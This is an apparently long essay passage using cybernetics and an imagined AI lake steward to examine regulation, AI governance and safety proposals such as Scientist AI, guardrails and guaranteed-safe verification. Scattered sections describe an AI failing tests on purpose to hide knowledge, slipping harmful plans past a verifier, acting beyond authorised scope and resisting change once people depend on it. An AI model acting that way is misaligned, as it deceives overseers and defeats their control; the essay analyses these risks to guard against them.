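| Five | decides what the whole is for | a council that chooses the good set |

Each unit in System One is itself a viable system with five subsystems. A bay contains boats, the lake contains bays, and a region contains lakes. Each unit deals with most of its own disturbances and sends an alarm to the next level only if it has not solved the problem within a set time. The higher levels therefore need far less variety than they would if every problem came to them.

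Beer used the model mainly to diagnose organisations. Without System Two, units fight over what they share. Without System Four, senior managers are drawn into daily crises, and the organisation, like a cat that has lost its higher brain, reacts when prodded but cannot plan. Managers may well find these descriptions useful, but it is hard to see what would refute the model. Beer acknowledged that nobody could prove it and said it should be falsifiable, but he also called the boundaries of a viable system, and even the number of its subsystems, arbitrary. An analyst who can redraw the boundaries after a failure can probably always find a defective subsystem.

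### Chile, 1971 to 1973

The largest application of Beer's ideas was Project Cybersyn in Chile, where Salvador Allende's socialist government had nationalised much of industry. Factories sent figures by telex to Santiago, and a computer program checked them for unusual changes. The system was designed to send a warning to the factory first, and to the next level up only if the factory failed to deal with the problem in time. The team also built an operations room where officials could see the state of industry on screens and make decisions together.

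Solving for Pattern's *Stafford Beer* (2013), a blog post, quotes Beer's target for the project, which was to make Chilean industry "fully effective in one year". In October 1972, truck owners went on strike, and the government used the telex machines to find out where goods were short and which trucks could still move them. The following September, the armed forces overthrew Allende, and Beer's staff destroyed the computer tapes.

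The strike showed that fast messages by telex help a government in an emergency, as Ashby would have expected from his comparison of regulators with communication channels. But a telex network would have been just as useful to a ministry that gave all the orders itself, so its success is weak evidence for spreading regulation among the factories. Testing Beer's design would have required comparing factories that used it with similar ones that did not, over several ordinary years. Chile had less than two years, and strikes and shortages disrupted much of that time.

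Another difficulty is that Beer's model requires somebody to decide what the whole system is for, but doesn't specify who that should be. Beer recalled that he had thought of the president as System Five, which has this role, but in 1972 Allende told him that System Five was the people. A year later, the generals took the role for themselves in a coup.

### Variety at every scale

The lobster fishery needed some decisions that differed from harbour to harbour and others that covered the whole coast. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, turned this need into a version of Ashby's law that applies at every scale. They divide the regulator into parts, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and pair each part with the local conditions that require distinct responses from it, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The regulator matches its environment only if

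H(*y*ᵢ|*x*ᵢ) = 0 for every part *i*.

Each part must respond differently to any two conditions that need different treatment. A national education policy fails this test if towns have different needs. Separate town policies on international trade also fail it, because trade requires the towns to act alike.

Suppose the lake has ten bays, each with a warden who can open or close it to fishing. Each warden does either equally often, so each has 1 bit of variety. The team's variety at scale 1 is the entropy of all ten wardens' combined actions. Splitting the team into two groups and adding their entropies gives a new total, and the increase is the variety at scale 2. Each further split of one group gives the variety at the next scale in the same way, until every warden is alone.

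If the wardens act independently, the first group has 10 bits and splitting it adds nothing. If they all open and close together, the first group has only 1 bit, because one warden's action tells you what the other nine are doing. Each split then adds 1 bit, since each new group repeats the same information. In the third arrangement below, the wardens form two teams of five, each acting as one, and the splits keep members of both teams in every group for as long as possible.

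| | Scale 1 | Each scale from 2 to 5 | Each scale from 6 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | 10 bits | 0 | 0 | 10 bits |
| Two teams of five | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 10 bits |
| All together | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 10 bits |

The total is always 10 bits. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove this as a sum rule, meaning that the varieties at all scales add up to the sum of the parts' individual varieties. If those individual varieties stay the same, the system can gain variety at large scales only by losing it at small ones.

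The multi-scale law states that a regulator can match its environment only if it has at least as much variety as the environment at every scale, provided both are grouped in the same way. If disease breaks out independently in each bay and each warden must close their bay only when disease is there, the environment has 10 bits at scale 1, and only the wardens who act separately have enough variety. If spawning perch swim from bay to bay, closing a few bays does not protect them, so all ten wardens must close their bays together. The environment then has 1 bit at every scale up to 10, and only the wardens who act together can match it. The two teams fail in both cases.

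More equipment eases the trade-off. If each warden also has an air pump, the wardens can close the bays together and run the pumps separately. They then have 11 bits at scale 1 and 1 bit at each scale from 2 to 10, or 20 bits in all. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a similar compromise in a hierarchy of seven people. If everyone follows the leader exactly, the group has no more variety at the smallest scale than the leader alone. If the leader decides some matters and leaves others to the subordinates, the group gains variety at small scales and loses some at large ones.

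Buffering can absorb many small disturbances. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of a surface that deflects raindrops without reacting to each one. Buffering seldom works against large disturbances, so a regulator with spare variety at small scales may still fail because it lacks a single large response.

The multi-scale law concerns what the parts do, regardless of who directs them, so it does not show that regulation needs many regulators. One AI that could close ten bays separately would have the same 10 bits as ten independent wardens. Acting together does not require a commander either, because ten wardens who never speak could all close their bays when the water reaches 12 °C. The law rules out a central steward that can issue only one order for the whole lake. If a central steward that can send a different order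 to each bay fails, it must be for some other reason, such as not knowing what to order.

### What AI changes

Much of the case against central regulators dates from a time when information moved slowly and people had to process it. Ashby's general could learn only a small part of what the enemy did each day. An ordinary data link carrying a million bits a second could transmit all of it in ten seconds. An AI steward could also run a copy of itself for each bay, read every probe continuously and change a pump setting within seconds.

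This weakens part of Hayek's argument. A steward that can read every boat's log doesn't need to add the northern and southern catches together. It could also take spoken reports and notice that three fishermen had mentioned a strange smell in the same inlet, a detail that a statistical form would have no place for. Hayek was right about the planners of 1945, but partly because they could receive and use so little detail.

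Hayek also made a deeper point that better data links do not answer. In a passage from his 1952 book *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2022), he describes a merchant's special knowledge as perhaps "a technique of ascertaining" local circumstances. Nobody can acquire such knowledge "once and for all". A good fisherman may not know where the perch will be tomorrow but does know how to look for them. An AI with a camera on every boat might learn to look too, so this point alone doesn't rule out a central steward.

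Some facts do not exist until people act. A household may not know how much money it would accept to stop fishing for a season until it gets an offer, hears what the neighbours were offered and talks it over. The steward can find out by making offers, but the households are then doing part of the regulating. Once they know that their answers affect the payments, they also have a reason to exaggerate the amount they need, and faster computation doesn't remove that reason.

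A steward's forecasts can also change what it is trying to forecast. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes how algorithms that predict house prices can influence the prices they later predict. If the lake's steward announced that perch would be scarce in August, the households might fish for them in July and cause the shortage themselves. A steward could allow for this if it knew how the households would react, but they would learn from its announcements too, and their reactions could change.

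Running many copies of an AI brings a different problem. If the underlying model misjudges a condition, all the copies that meet it are likely to misjudge it in the same way. Ten copies can still respond to ten local outbreaks as well as ten human wardens could, if each reads its own bay's instruments and acts on them. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that exact replicas add scale but no variety at the smallest scale, but by replicas they mean units that all behave identically, and copies that respond to different instruments are not replicas in this sense.

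Suppose three AI stewards on Ostrom's coast each fail one time in ten, and half of each steward's failures come from a fault they all share. All three will then fail together about 5% of the time, which is fifty times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent. Each steward's own failure rate is the same in both cases.

Kolt and colleagues give reasons to expect AI systems to share some failures. Developers build many systems on the same few large models because training a new one is expensive, so a small defect in one model can turn up wherever people use it. An attack that works against one system may also work against others with a similar design. Kolt and colleagues do not measure how often such systems fail together, and the figure of one half in the example above is invented. Human wardens can share mistakes too, especially if they trained at the same college, but they would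 seldom be as alike as copies of one program.

### Many local AI stewards

Some proposals would keep AI's speed and attention to detail but divide the work among many stewards. In their "6-Pack of Care", Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, propose local AI stewards called *kami*, after Shinto spirits associated with particular places. Each kami would be bounded, serving one place or community without trying to extend its reach. Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov's Gaia Network would instead connect many agents, each with a model of its own part of the world, so they could learn from one another.

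A kami for each bay would suit the disease outbreaks, which call for separate responses, but protecting the spawning perch would require all the kami to act together. The boundaries that stop any one kami from taking over the lake would also stop it from closing its neighbours' bays. Closing all the bays together would require something else, such as a treaty among them or a steward for the whole lake with power over only that decision. Ostrom's other warnings also apply. A kami that served only the families already fishing in its bay could keep newcomers out very efficiently, so newcomers would need a court or council to appeal to.

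The Gaia Network is more useful where one place can learn from another. If a lake in the next valley had already released phosphorus from its mud, its agent could warn the others years before their own water changed. But agents that share their conclusions also share their mistakes, and the more closely they agree, the less protection there is in having many of them. Ostrom wanted local authorities to stay independent and to pass on what had worked, but she did not say how much of one to give up for the other. One compromise would be for stewards to share measurements, such as mud cores, but each interpret them with a different model.

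## The view that the capability a steward needs is itself a danger

A steward able to protect the lake against every kind of disturbance would have a wide range of actions and detailed knowledge of the water, the fish and the households. Some researchers fear this combination in a powerful AI. Applied to stewardship, their argument raises four concerns. Actions that can counter many disturbances can also cause many harms. A model accurate enough to prevent a collapse can also help someone cause one. Where people are part of the system, the steward has to predict them, which makes it easier to influence them. And people who rely on a steward for long enough may forget how to manage without it.

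In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), intelligence (its knowledge and ability to reason) and goal-directedness (its preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, such as escaping human control. Ashby's law concerns affordances, and the good regulator theorem concerns knowledge. A steward also prefers a clear lake to a green one, so it has all three.

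### The power to hold a lake and the power to steer it

A steward strictly needs only to be able to keep the lake in a regulating set. This requires one action in each state of the set that leads to another state in the set. Steering the lake to any state would require a route from every state to every other, including the ruined ones.

The two powers are hard to separate in practice. In the lake with the small store of phosphorus, for example, the mud releases ten units a year, the water now holds 25, and the limit is 50. One steward has a treatment plant that removes up to ten units a year. Another has the same plant and a gate on a farm drain. Opening the gate can top up the lake in a drought, but leaving it open for a year adds 30 units of phosphorus.

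| Equipment | Can hold phosphorus at 25 units | Can top up the lake in a drought | Fastest way past 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant only | yes | no | three years, by stopping the plant |
| Plant and gate | yes | yes | one year, by also opening the gate |

The gate gives the steward an extra response to an extra disturbance, as Ashby's law requires, but it also lets a faulty or hostile steward ruin the lake in a third of the time. A steward with only the plant can still do harm by neglect, which a ban on actions would not prevent.

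Limits on actions can remove much of the added danger. An engineer could fit a lock that keeps the gate shut unless the water falls below a certain mark. This wouldn't weaken the steward's control, because it needs the gate only in a drought. Cruder limits can weaken it considerably. If a steward uses all its responses equally often and a ban removes half of them, the minimum entropy of outcomes under Ashby's law rises by 1 bit.

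Harmful combinations of actions are harder to ban than single harmful actions. Closing the sluice may be safe on its own, and so may opening the drain, but doing both would trap the fertiliser in the lake. An engineer who tested ten two-position controls one at a time would check very few of their 1,024 combined settings.

A steward may also be able to take actions that nobody listed. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still affect the world through the people who operate it. A steward that could only advise the council would still change the lake whenever the council took its advice. In 2026, AI developers reported several cases of agents acting outside the scope their operators had authorised, so locking the gate is safer than instructing the steward to leave it shut.

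Limiting a steward's territory, as Tang and Green propose for their kami, also limits the damage it can do.

### One model for many objectives

According to Richens and colleagues, an agent with an accurate world model can use it to find good policies for "any well-defined objective", without further data or practice. Suppose the fish stock collapses if it falls below 150 tonnes at spawning time. A steward that knows this can set a quota that keeps the stock safely above that level. A fish farm owner who wanted the lake's fishery to fail could use the same figure to decide how much to catch.

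The agents in the paper's main theorem can move a system into a new state as well as keep it in its current one. With unlimited time, a perfect agent could reach any state it chose. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1, if asked to produce a lake with hardly any fish, would succeed at least 90% of the time. The theorem therefore describes a more dangerous agent than a steward needs to be.

Preventing a collapse can also take less knowledge than causing one efficiently. A steward that never lets the stock fall below 400 tonnes doesn't need to know whether the threshold is 150 or 300. The households give up some of their catch for this margin, but the model then contains less that anyone could misuse. A steward that runs the lake close to its limits needs to know precisely where the thresholds lie, and anyone who gained control of it would know too.

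A model is also useless for objectives that involve things it doesn't cover. A model of a lake's phosphorus and perch, for example, wouldn't help an AI break into a bank. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI with knowledge of only one field may be safe enough to use as an agent, although they warn that several such AIs might collude. This reply is weaker for a lake's steward than for a program that reads medical scans, because the lake's health depends on farming, markets, weather and local politics, so the steward needs knowledge of more than one field.

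Supervisors could instead extract the steward's model and inspect it. The procedure of Richens and colleagues recovers the model from a policy and known goals. They relate it to two older procedures: planning, which produces a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a model. Supervisors might therefore extract the model first, then use it to infer the steward's goals from its everyday decisions.

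Inferring a steward's goal would require evidence from varied conditions. A steward that keeps the stock at 450 tonnes might be protecting the fish or only the income from next year's catch. Its decisions would look the same until the two aims required different ones, for example if the market for perch disappeared. Richens and colleagues cite a proof that observers can fully identify an agent's goal only if they can watch it in several environments, even if it behaves perfectly.

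Extraction can also miss part of what a steward knows. Richens and colleagues describe an agent that has learned a good model but makes mistakes in planning, so its choices don't reflect its knowledge. A steward could also hide its knowledge by failing some of the examiner's tests on purpose. Extraction can therefore provide good evidence that a steward knows something, but only poor evidence that it doesn't.

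### Forty households in the model

The households are part of the regulated system, so the steward has to predict how they will respond to a quota or a payment. It can also use a table of how they respond to each possible message to choose which one to send. This gives the steward some influence even if it only publishes accurate forecasts.

Suppose most households keep to the quota only if they expect the others to do so. If the steward forecasts that 36 of the 40 will comply, 36 do, and if it forecasts ten, only ten do. Either forecast would come true, so a steward judged only on accuracy could publish either one, and its choice would decide what happened to the fish. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem for any AI that makes predictions. One of their remedies is to have the AI predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The steward might then forecast that 25 households would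 comply. It could no longer choose between forecasts that would both come true, but its forecast would become wrong once people read it.

A later version of their proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), leaves the choice to a separate program that follows explicit rules, which people can audit. The council might adopt a rule that when either of two forecasts would come true if published, the steward must publish the one that leaves more fish in the lake. The forecast would still influence the households, but they could find out how and object.

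Influence is not always a reason for concern. A payment for leaving a strip of land unploughed is meant to influence farmers, and they know what it is for. The danger is greater if the steward knows which family is in debt and which one copies a respected neighbour, and uses this to send each a different message without explaining why.

One protection is to give the steward less information about individuals. If each of the forty households decides each day whether to fish, their decisions can carry up to 40 bits. The total number of boats that go out has 41 possible values, so it carries at most 5.4 bits. With only the total, the steward can often adjust the quota but can't single anybody out. Hayek's objection to totals still applies, because a total would not show that everyone had moved to the southern basin. Separate totals for ten bays, with four households in each, would carry up to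 23 bits and show where people were fishing without identifying the families.

### When nobody else can run the lake

People can lose control of a system without any AI taking it from them. Chin and colleagues argue that AI systems far below superhuman ability can already cause this. They compare people in this position to a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. They also distinguish levels of control. If the lake's wardens forgot how to set the pumps, the council could still decide what a healthy lake was. The loss would be greater if the council no longer understood the choices well enough to change its mind.

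An off switch is useful only if someone can take over in time. On the lake with the small store, phosphorus passes its limit three years after the treatment plant stops. If new staff need four years to learn to run the plant, the council could switch the steward off but would lose the lake. The steward could refuse to change its behaviour, or its owner could raise the price, and the council would have little choice but to accept.

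The steward can make itself easier to replace by keeping the lake well inside its limits. With some spare capacity, the plant could first bring the phosphorus down to 5 units. The lake would then stay within its limits for almost five years after a shutdown, long enough to train the staff. The council could also require people to run the lake themselves for one month a year, although they would make some mistakes. The council would also have to keep control of its records, instruments and legal powers, since a trained warden could do nothing without access to the pumps.

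How quickly the skills would fade is an empirical question, so an argument from definitions cannot settle it. People would have little chance to practise on a lake that needs a decision every few minutes. They might have enough if the lake needed only a few large decisions a year, the steward explained its reasons, and people sometimes had to decide before seeing its advice.

### Scientist AI

The proposals that respond most directly to the whole argument separate knowing from acting. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals of its own. It would combine a world model that generates theories of cause and effect with an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

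The system would keep several theories and weight them by how well they fit the data and how simple they are. Suppose two theories explain twenty years of clear water equally well and are equally simple. Under one, the mud holds little phosphorus, and ending the payments to farmers carries a 4% risk of a lasting bloom. Under the other, the mud holds a lot and the risk is 80%. The system would weight the two equally and report a 42% risk. A system that had settled on the first theory would have reported 4%, despite having no grounds for preferring that theory to the second.

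Its training data would also distinguish facts from claims. If the chairman of the fishing co-operative writes that the lake has never been healthier, the data would record that he wrote it, and the system would have to estimate separately whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this would stop the system from picking up human motives from the human writing it learns from. The system would also start afresh with each question, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

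The 2026 paper adds a condition, consequence-invariance, under which training may reward the predictor for fitting a fixed set of data but never for what happens after someone uses its predictions. A predictor trained this way would have no incentive to make the lake easier to predict, for example by persuading the council to drain it. A separate program, the scaffold, would propose actions. The predictor would estimate the harm from each action, and a guardrail would block any action that raised the risk too far above the risk of doing nothing.

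The comparison uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If opening the sluice raises the risk of a mass death of fish from 1% to 3%, the log-odds rise by about 1.1, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would block the action. In a heatwave, running the pumps might reduce the risk from 60% to 20%, and the guardrail would allow it. Comparing each action with inaction suits a steward because doing nothing can also let a lake die.

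The same paper gives a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The paper groups all possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is the most that training could multiply this proportion. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, or a few very large ones. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

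This guarantee concerns hidden goals, but a steward can also fail through ignorance. An honest predictor that had no data from mud cores might underestimate the phosphorus, and the steward could lose the lake through that one error. The paper excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also leaves open whether the data contain enough information for even an ideal predictor to recognise the relevant hazards.

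Separating the predictor from the scaffold doesn't remove agency from stewardship either, because someone or something still has to turn predictions about the lake into quotas and pump settings. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding back the results. A steward built on a Scientist AI would work in much this way, with a guardrail added. The 2026 argument does not cover the safety of such a scaffold, or of several predictors that interact. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

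The separation does let people see where the power lies. They can examine the scaffold's goals and the guardrail's threshold without searching for them inside a trained network. They could also leave out the scaffold and make the decisions themselves if the lake changes slowly enough.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions would affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result is a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, set up the Safeguarded AI programme, led by Dalrymple, to develop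 this approach.

The world model only has to cover the effects that matter to the specification, and where possible it should err on the side of caution. For the lake, the specification might be that phosphorus must stay at or below 50 units for the next ten years. Nobody has taken a core of the mud, so the model gives only a range for the phosphorus it releases, between ten and twenty units a year. The water now holds 25 units. If the steward plans to remove ten units a year, the verifier assumes the worst case, calculates that the water will hold 55 units in the third year, and rejects the plan. It would accept a plan to remove twenty units a year.

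The verifier has protected the lake even though the kind of mud is unknown, but this requires a plant twice as large as the lake would need if it had the small store. If the steward can afford only the smaller plant, the verifier cannot approve any plan, and refusing them all would let the phosphorus rise even faster. A mud core would help more than better verification, because it would narrow the range that the verifier has to allow for.

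Richens and colleagues say a major obstacle to approaches like this one is that AI agents may become capable in complex environments before people can model those environments. They suggest extracting the missing model from the agent. That would give the verifier a better model of ordinary events, but the verifier would have the same gaps in its knowledge as the steward. If neither had learned about rare collapses, the verifier would approve the plans that led to them. An extracted model is therefore more useful as a second opinion than as the only basis for a guarantee.

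### Does the verifier need a good model too?

A verifier is a regulator whose disturbances are the steward's proposals and whose responses are "approve" and "reject". It succeeds if only safe plans go ahead. Two responses are enough for any number of plans, because each plan needs only one of them. The difficulty is knowing which one to give, so the good regulator problem reappears as the verifier's need for knowledge.

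Verifying a plan demands less than finding one. A steward may have to search all 1,024 settings of its controls for a good one, while the verifier has to check only the setting that the steward proposes. The verifier's model can also be crude as long as it is pessimistic, because rejecting a safe plan wastes an opportunity, while approving an unsafe one may lose the lake. In the phosphorus example, a range was enough. The model might even be simple enough for the birdwatcher and the fishing co-operative to check themselves.

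A capable steward makes the verifier's task harder. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. If the steward proposes a single harmful plan by mistake, it will almost certainly be rejected. If the steward tries a thousand different harmful plans, and the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is about 63%. The steward need not intend any harm. If it searches for plans that score well on some other goal, the ones that pass may include some whose risks the verifier has missed. Supervisors can reduce the danger by investigating after the first few rejections instead of allowing unlimited attempts.

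Bengio and colleagues (2025) require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the guarded AI can't easily get round it. A second system must therefore have the dangerous knowledge too. They consider this acceptable because the guardrail would have no goals and could do little except give probabilities. Whether it is acceptable for the lake depends on who else can query the guardrail, since a system that recognises every way to ruin the lake could also describe those ways.

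Verification also doesn't require an endless series of verifiers, because at some point people can test a model against the world. They can take a core, compare its phosphorus with what the model predicted, and widen the range if the model was wrong. This works for gradual changes in the lake, but not for a collapse that has never happened, because there is no record to compare with the model.

### Mick Ashby's ethical regulator theorem

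Mick Ashby, of the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, tried to build safety into the theory of regulation. In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020), he observed that a regulator that is "good" in Conant and Ashby's sense is effective at regulating but may be bad in other ways. His ethical regulator theorem lists nine requisites that he claims are together necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical.

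| Requisite | Meaning | Example on the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | clearly ranked goals | oxygen comes before income |
| Truth | reliable information about the past and present | two oxygen probes that agree |
| Variety | a wide enough choice of actions | sluice, pumps and quotas |
| Predictability | models of the system and of the regulator | a forecast of blooms |
| Intelligence | the ability to choose the best action | a planner that compares options |
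| Influence | channels through which actions take effect | pumps that reach both basins |
| Ethics | clearly ranked rules that override the goals | no secret payments |
| Integrity | protection against tampering | sealed instruments |
| Transparency | records that can prove ethical behaviour afterwards | a secure log of decisions |

He holds that a regulator needs only the first six requisites to be effective. He expresses effectiveness as the product of six scores between 0 and 1, so a very low score on any one of them makes overall effectiveness very low. Ethical rules reduce the score for variety because they remove some of the available actions. An honest politician is therefore at a disadvantage against an equally able one who lies. He also concludes that a designer who doesn't ask for a secure, ethical system will get an insecure, unethical one, since the last three requisites cost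 money and don't increase effectiveness.

This is a very weak proof. Mick Ashby argues that each requisite is necessary by asking readers to cover it with a thumb in a diagram and consider whether the remaining system could work. But the fixed half-open sluice behind the stone sill has one response, no information and no intelligence, yet it keeps the water clear, so not every requisite is necessary for effectiveness. He could reply that the engineers who built the sill supplied what the sluice lacks, but that defends the theorem only by expanding the regulator to include whoever supplied the missing requisites.

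He argues that the nine requisites are sufficient because he has found no system that needs anything else. He calls this claim "easily refutable" and says that if somebody finds a missing requisite, he will add it to the list and assert the claim again. Because he would extend the list to cover any counterexample, the claim is not a theorem. The formula for effectiveness has a similar problem, because he concedes that nobody can calculate meaningful values for it. He nevertheless argues in *How to Apply the Ethical Regulator Theorem to Crises* that the root cause of any failure to avert a crisis must lie within the nine requisites. This follows only if they are sufficient, which he has not proved.

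He also uses "ethical" narrowly, to mean obeying the laws and customs of the society in which the regulator operates. He accepts that a law-abiding machine might obey unjust laws like those of Nazi Germany, and he leaves that problem to politics. If the council lawfully decided to give the whole quota to two large boats, his ethical steward would help put the forty households out of work.

The list is more useful as a set of questions for an inspector. Integrity and transparency in particular cover dangers that the two older results do not. Mick Ashby's own example is the Boeing 737 MAX. On the basic model, the flight-control software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the aircraft's nose and the airflow. False readings led the software to force the nose down in October 2018 and March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The software had enough control over the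 aircraft to crash it without having a harmful goal. A steward that relied on one faulty oxygen probe could likewise damage the lake while following its rules exactly.

Mick Ashby thinks an AI could safely generate any plan, as long as ethical rules could veto its actions. But a rule against killing fish can veto a plan to close the sluice only if something predicts that closing it will kill fish. The veto therefore depends on the same knowledge of the lake as the steward's plans.

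## What a steward should hold steady and what it should let vary

How many responses a steward needs and how much it must know depend on what counts as success. Conant and Ashby judged a regulator by how steady its outcomes were. Virgo and colleagues ask only whether the system stays within a set of good states, which can allow a lot of variation. The two standards nearly coincide for a thermostat but can conflict for a fishery or a forest, and ecologists have found cases where managers helped ruin an ecosystem by trying to keep it steady.

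### A steady room at 350°F

Strix's *Every Good Regulator Must Be a Model* describes how Conant and Ashby started with a set of good outcomes, such as shots that hit the pheasant. Their 1970 test of success then required only low entropy, whether or not the outcomes were good. Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, gave the example of a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350°F (177°C). Nobody could live in the room, but the thermostat would pass the test because the entropy of the room's temperature would be close to zero.

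Alfred Harwood defends low entropy as one ingredient of success. A thermostat that let a room's temperature vary evenly between −25°C and 75°C would average a pleasant 25°C and still be useless, so a good thermostat has to narrow the spread. This is true of a room because the occupants want one temperature, but in a lake some of the spread is worth keeping.

Lower entropy is not always better, as one of Conant and Ashby's own examples, the species of fish in a trawl, shows. If a fish picked at random from a lake's catch is equally likely to be a perch, a pike, a roach or a bream, the entropy is 2 bits, and a steward could reduce it to zero by wiping out three of the four species. Ecologists use the same formula, which they call the Shannon index, to measure diversity, and they usually regard a fall as a loss.

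The criterion gives opposite advice about the same lake depending on how the outcomes are described. If each fish counts as an outcome, a steward scores better by making the lake uniform. A defender of the criterion could instead treat each year's whole mix of species as a single outcome, and a lake with the same mix every year would then have zero entropy and keep all its fish.

People respond to such scores too. According to the Northern Rockies Fire Science Network, if superiors judge fire managers by how well they keep fire out, suppression becomes the dominant practice and the less tangible ecological benefits of fire get less attention. In fire-prone forests, dead wood and brush then build up, and later fires burn hotter and are harder to control.

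### Hatchery salmon

*Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) described a general pattern behind such failures. Managers reduce the natural variation in a system, and the system becomes less able to absorb shocks. The early results are good, so their agency concentrates on controlling efficiently and cuts research and monitoring. Industries invest on the assumption that the good results will last, and they demand more control when trouble comes. Holling and Meffe thought the approach suited problems that are "well-bounded, clearly defined, relatively simple", and that people had wrongly applied it to nature.

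Pacific salmon are one of the best-documented cases. In 1875, Spencer Baird, the head of the United States fisheries commission, warned that dams, overfishing and habitat loss would destroy the salmon of the Columbia River. He recommended hatcheries to maintain the supply without unpopular restrictions on fishing. *Reconnecting Social and Ecological Resilience in Salmon Ecosystems* (Bottom, Jones and colleagues, 2009) describes how biologists then chose which fish would breed, controlled the conditions in which the young grew, decided when and where to release them, and killed predators.

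Before European settlement, an estimated 10 to 16 million salmon returned to the Columbia each year. By the 1990s around one million returned, and about 80% or more of them came from hatcheries. Of an estimated 385 separate populations, 212 were extinct. Regulators closed the coho fishery along the whole Pacific Northwest coast in 1994 and the Chinook fishery in 2008.

Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, explains how hatcheries could harm wild fish. They quickly made catches larger and more predictable, which attracted more boats, and the extra fishing wiped out less productive wild populations. Suppose, for illustration, that each hatchery fish that escapes the nets leaves ten adult offspring, each wild fish leaves two, and the fleet catches 80% of both because they swim together. With one fish in five left to breed, the hatchery population can still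 double each generation, but the wild one shrinks to 40% of its former size, so 10,000 wild fish become 256 after four generations. The total catch would not reveal this decline, because the growing number of hatchery fish would make up for it.

The fish that remained were also more alike. Young Chinook in one small Oregon river, the Sixes, follow five different patterns of moving between fresh water, the estuary and the sea, so a bad year in one place need not harm all of them. Hatcheries tend to narrow such differences. According to a University of British Columbia post (2019), hatcheries in Washington State appear to have selected for sockeye that spawn earlier than wild sockeye in the same river, although the young of early spawners generally survive less well. The fishing industry came to depend on a few artificially supported stocks, whose productivity fell when ocean conditions changed.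 Biologists had long assumed that what happened to young fish in fresh water determined population size, so their model left out the ocean.

It is uncertain how much of the decline the hatcheries caused. The Columbia also has large dams, and Bottom and colleagues list hatcheries as one main cause alongside dams, overfishing and habitat loss. About 71% of the salmon and trout populations known historically across the western United States still exist. The history is good evidence that a century of control failed to keep the fish abundant, but weaker evidence that steadiness itself caused the decline.

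Holling gives a clearer example of useful variation. On the grasslands of eastern and southern Africa, wild herds used to graze an area heavily and then move on. Heavy grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, while rest favoured faster-growing grasses that do not, so both kinds persisted. Ranchers replaced the herds with a moderate, constant number of cattle. The fast-growing grasses took over and the land produced more, until a drought killed them and woody shrubs spread in their place.

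Cox (2016), in *The Pathology of Command and Control*, found that the theory's main proponents had stated it loosely and inconsistently, which makes it hard to test. He also describes a well-established counter-argument that aiming at one target may protect other things the target depends on. The United States Endangered Species Act works partly on this principle, because protecting a species means protecting its habitat. On the lake, a steward told only to protect trout would have to keep the deep water full of oxygen, but it would have no such reason to look after the forty households. Cox also points out that every kind of government involves some control and simplification, so the useful question is how much of each to use.

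### Three models of smoothing

In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) isolated the effect of reducing variation. They used three existing models of ecosystems that can tip from a good state into a bad one, and ran each with and without a manager who reduced variation over periods of a few years. They compared how much pollution, fishing or grazing each system could withstand before it tipped.

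The first model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Without random shocks, the modelled lake stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enters it each year, and becomes permanently green above 1.84 grams. Between those values, phosphorus moves back and forth between the mud and the water. The manager runs a sewage plant and adjusts its discharge in response to recent shocks. These adjustments make the water steadier over periods shorter than about six years but more variable over longer ones, and the lake leaves its clear state at a lower average phosphorus input.

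The second model is of a fished population. In one version the manager damps the environmental shocks, and in the other the manager adjusts the catch to keep it steady. In both versions, the population collapsed at a lower rate of fishing than it did without smoothing. Adjusting the catch also raised the average catch slightly, which accounts for some of the harm in the second version.

In the third model, cattle graze a savanna where grass competes with woody plants. A manager who cleared woody plants to keep the grass steady from year to year lost all the grass at a stocking level that the unmanaged savanna could sustain. A manager who damped the slow swings in grass and accepted larger yearly ones had plenty of grass at every stocking level simulated.

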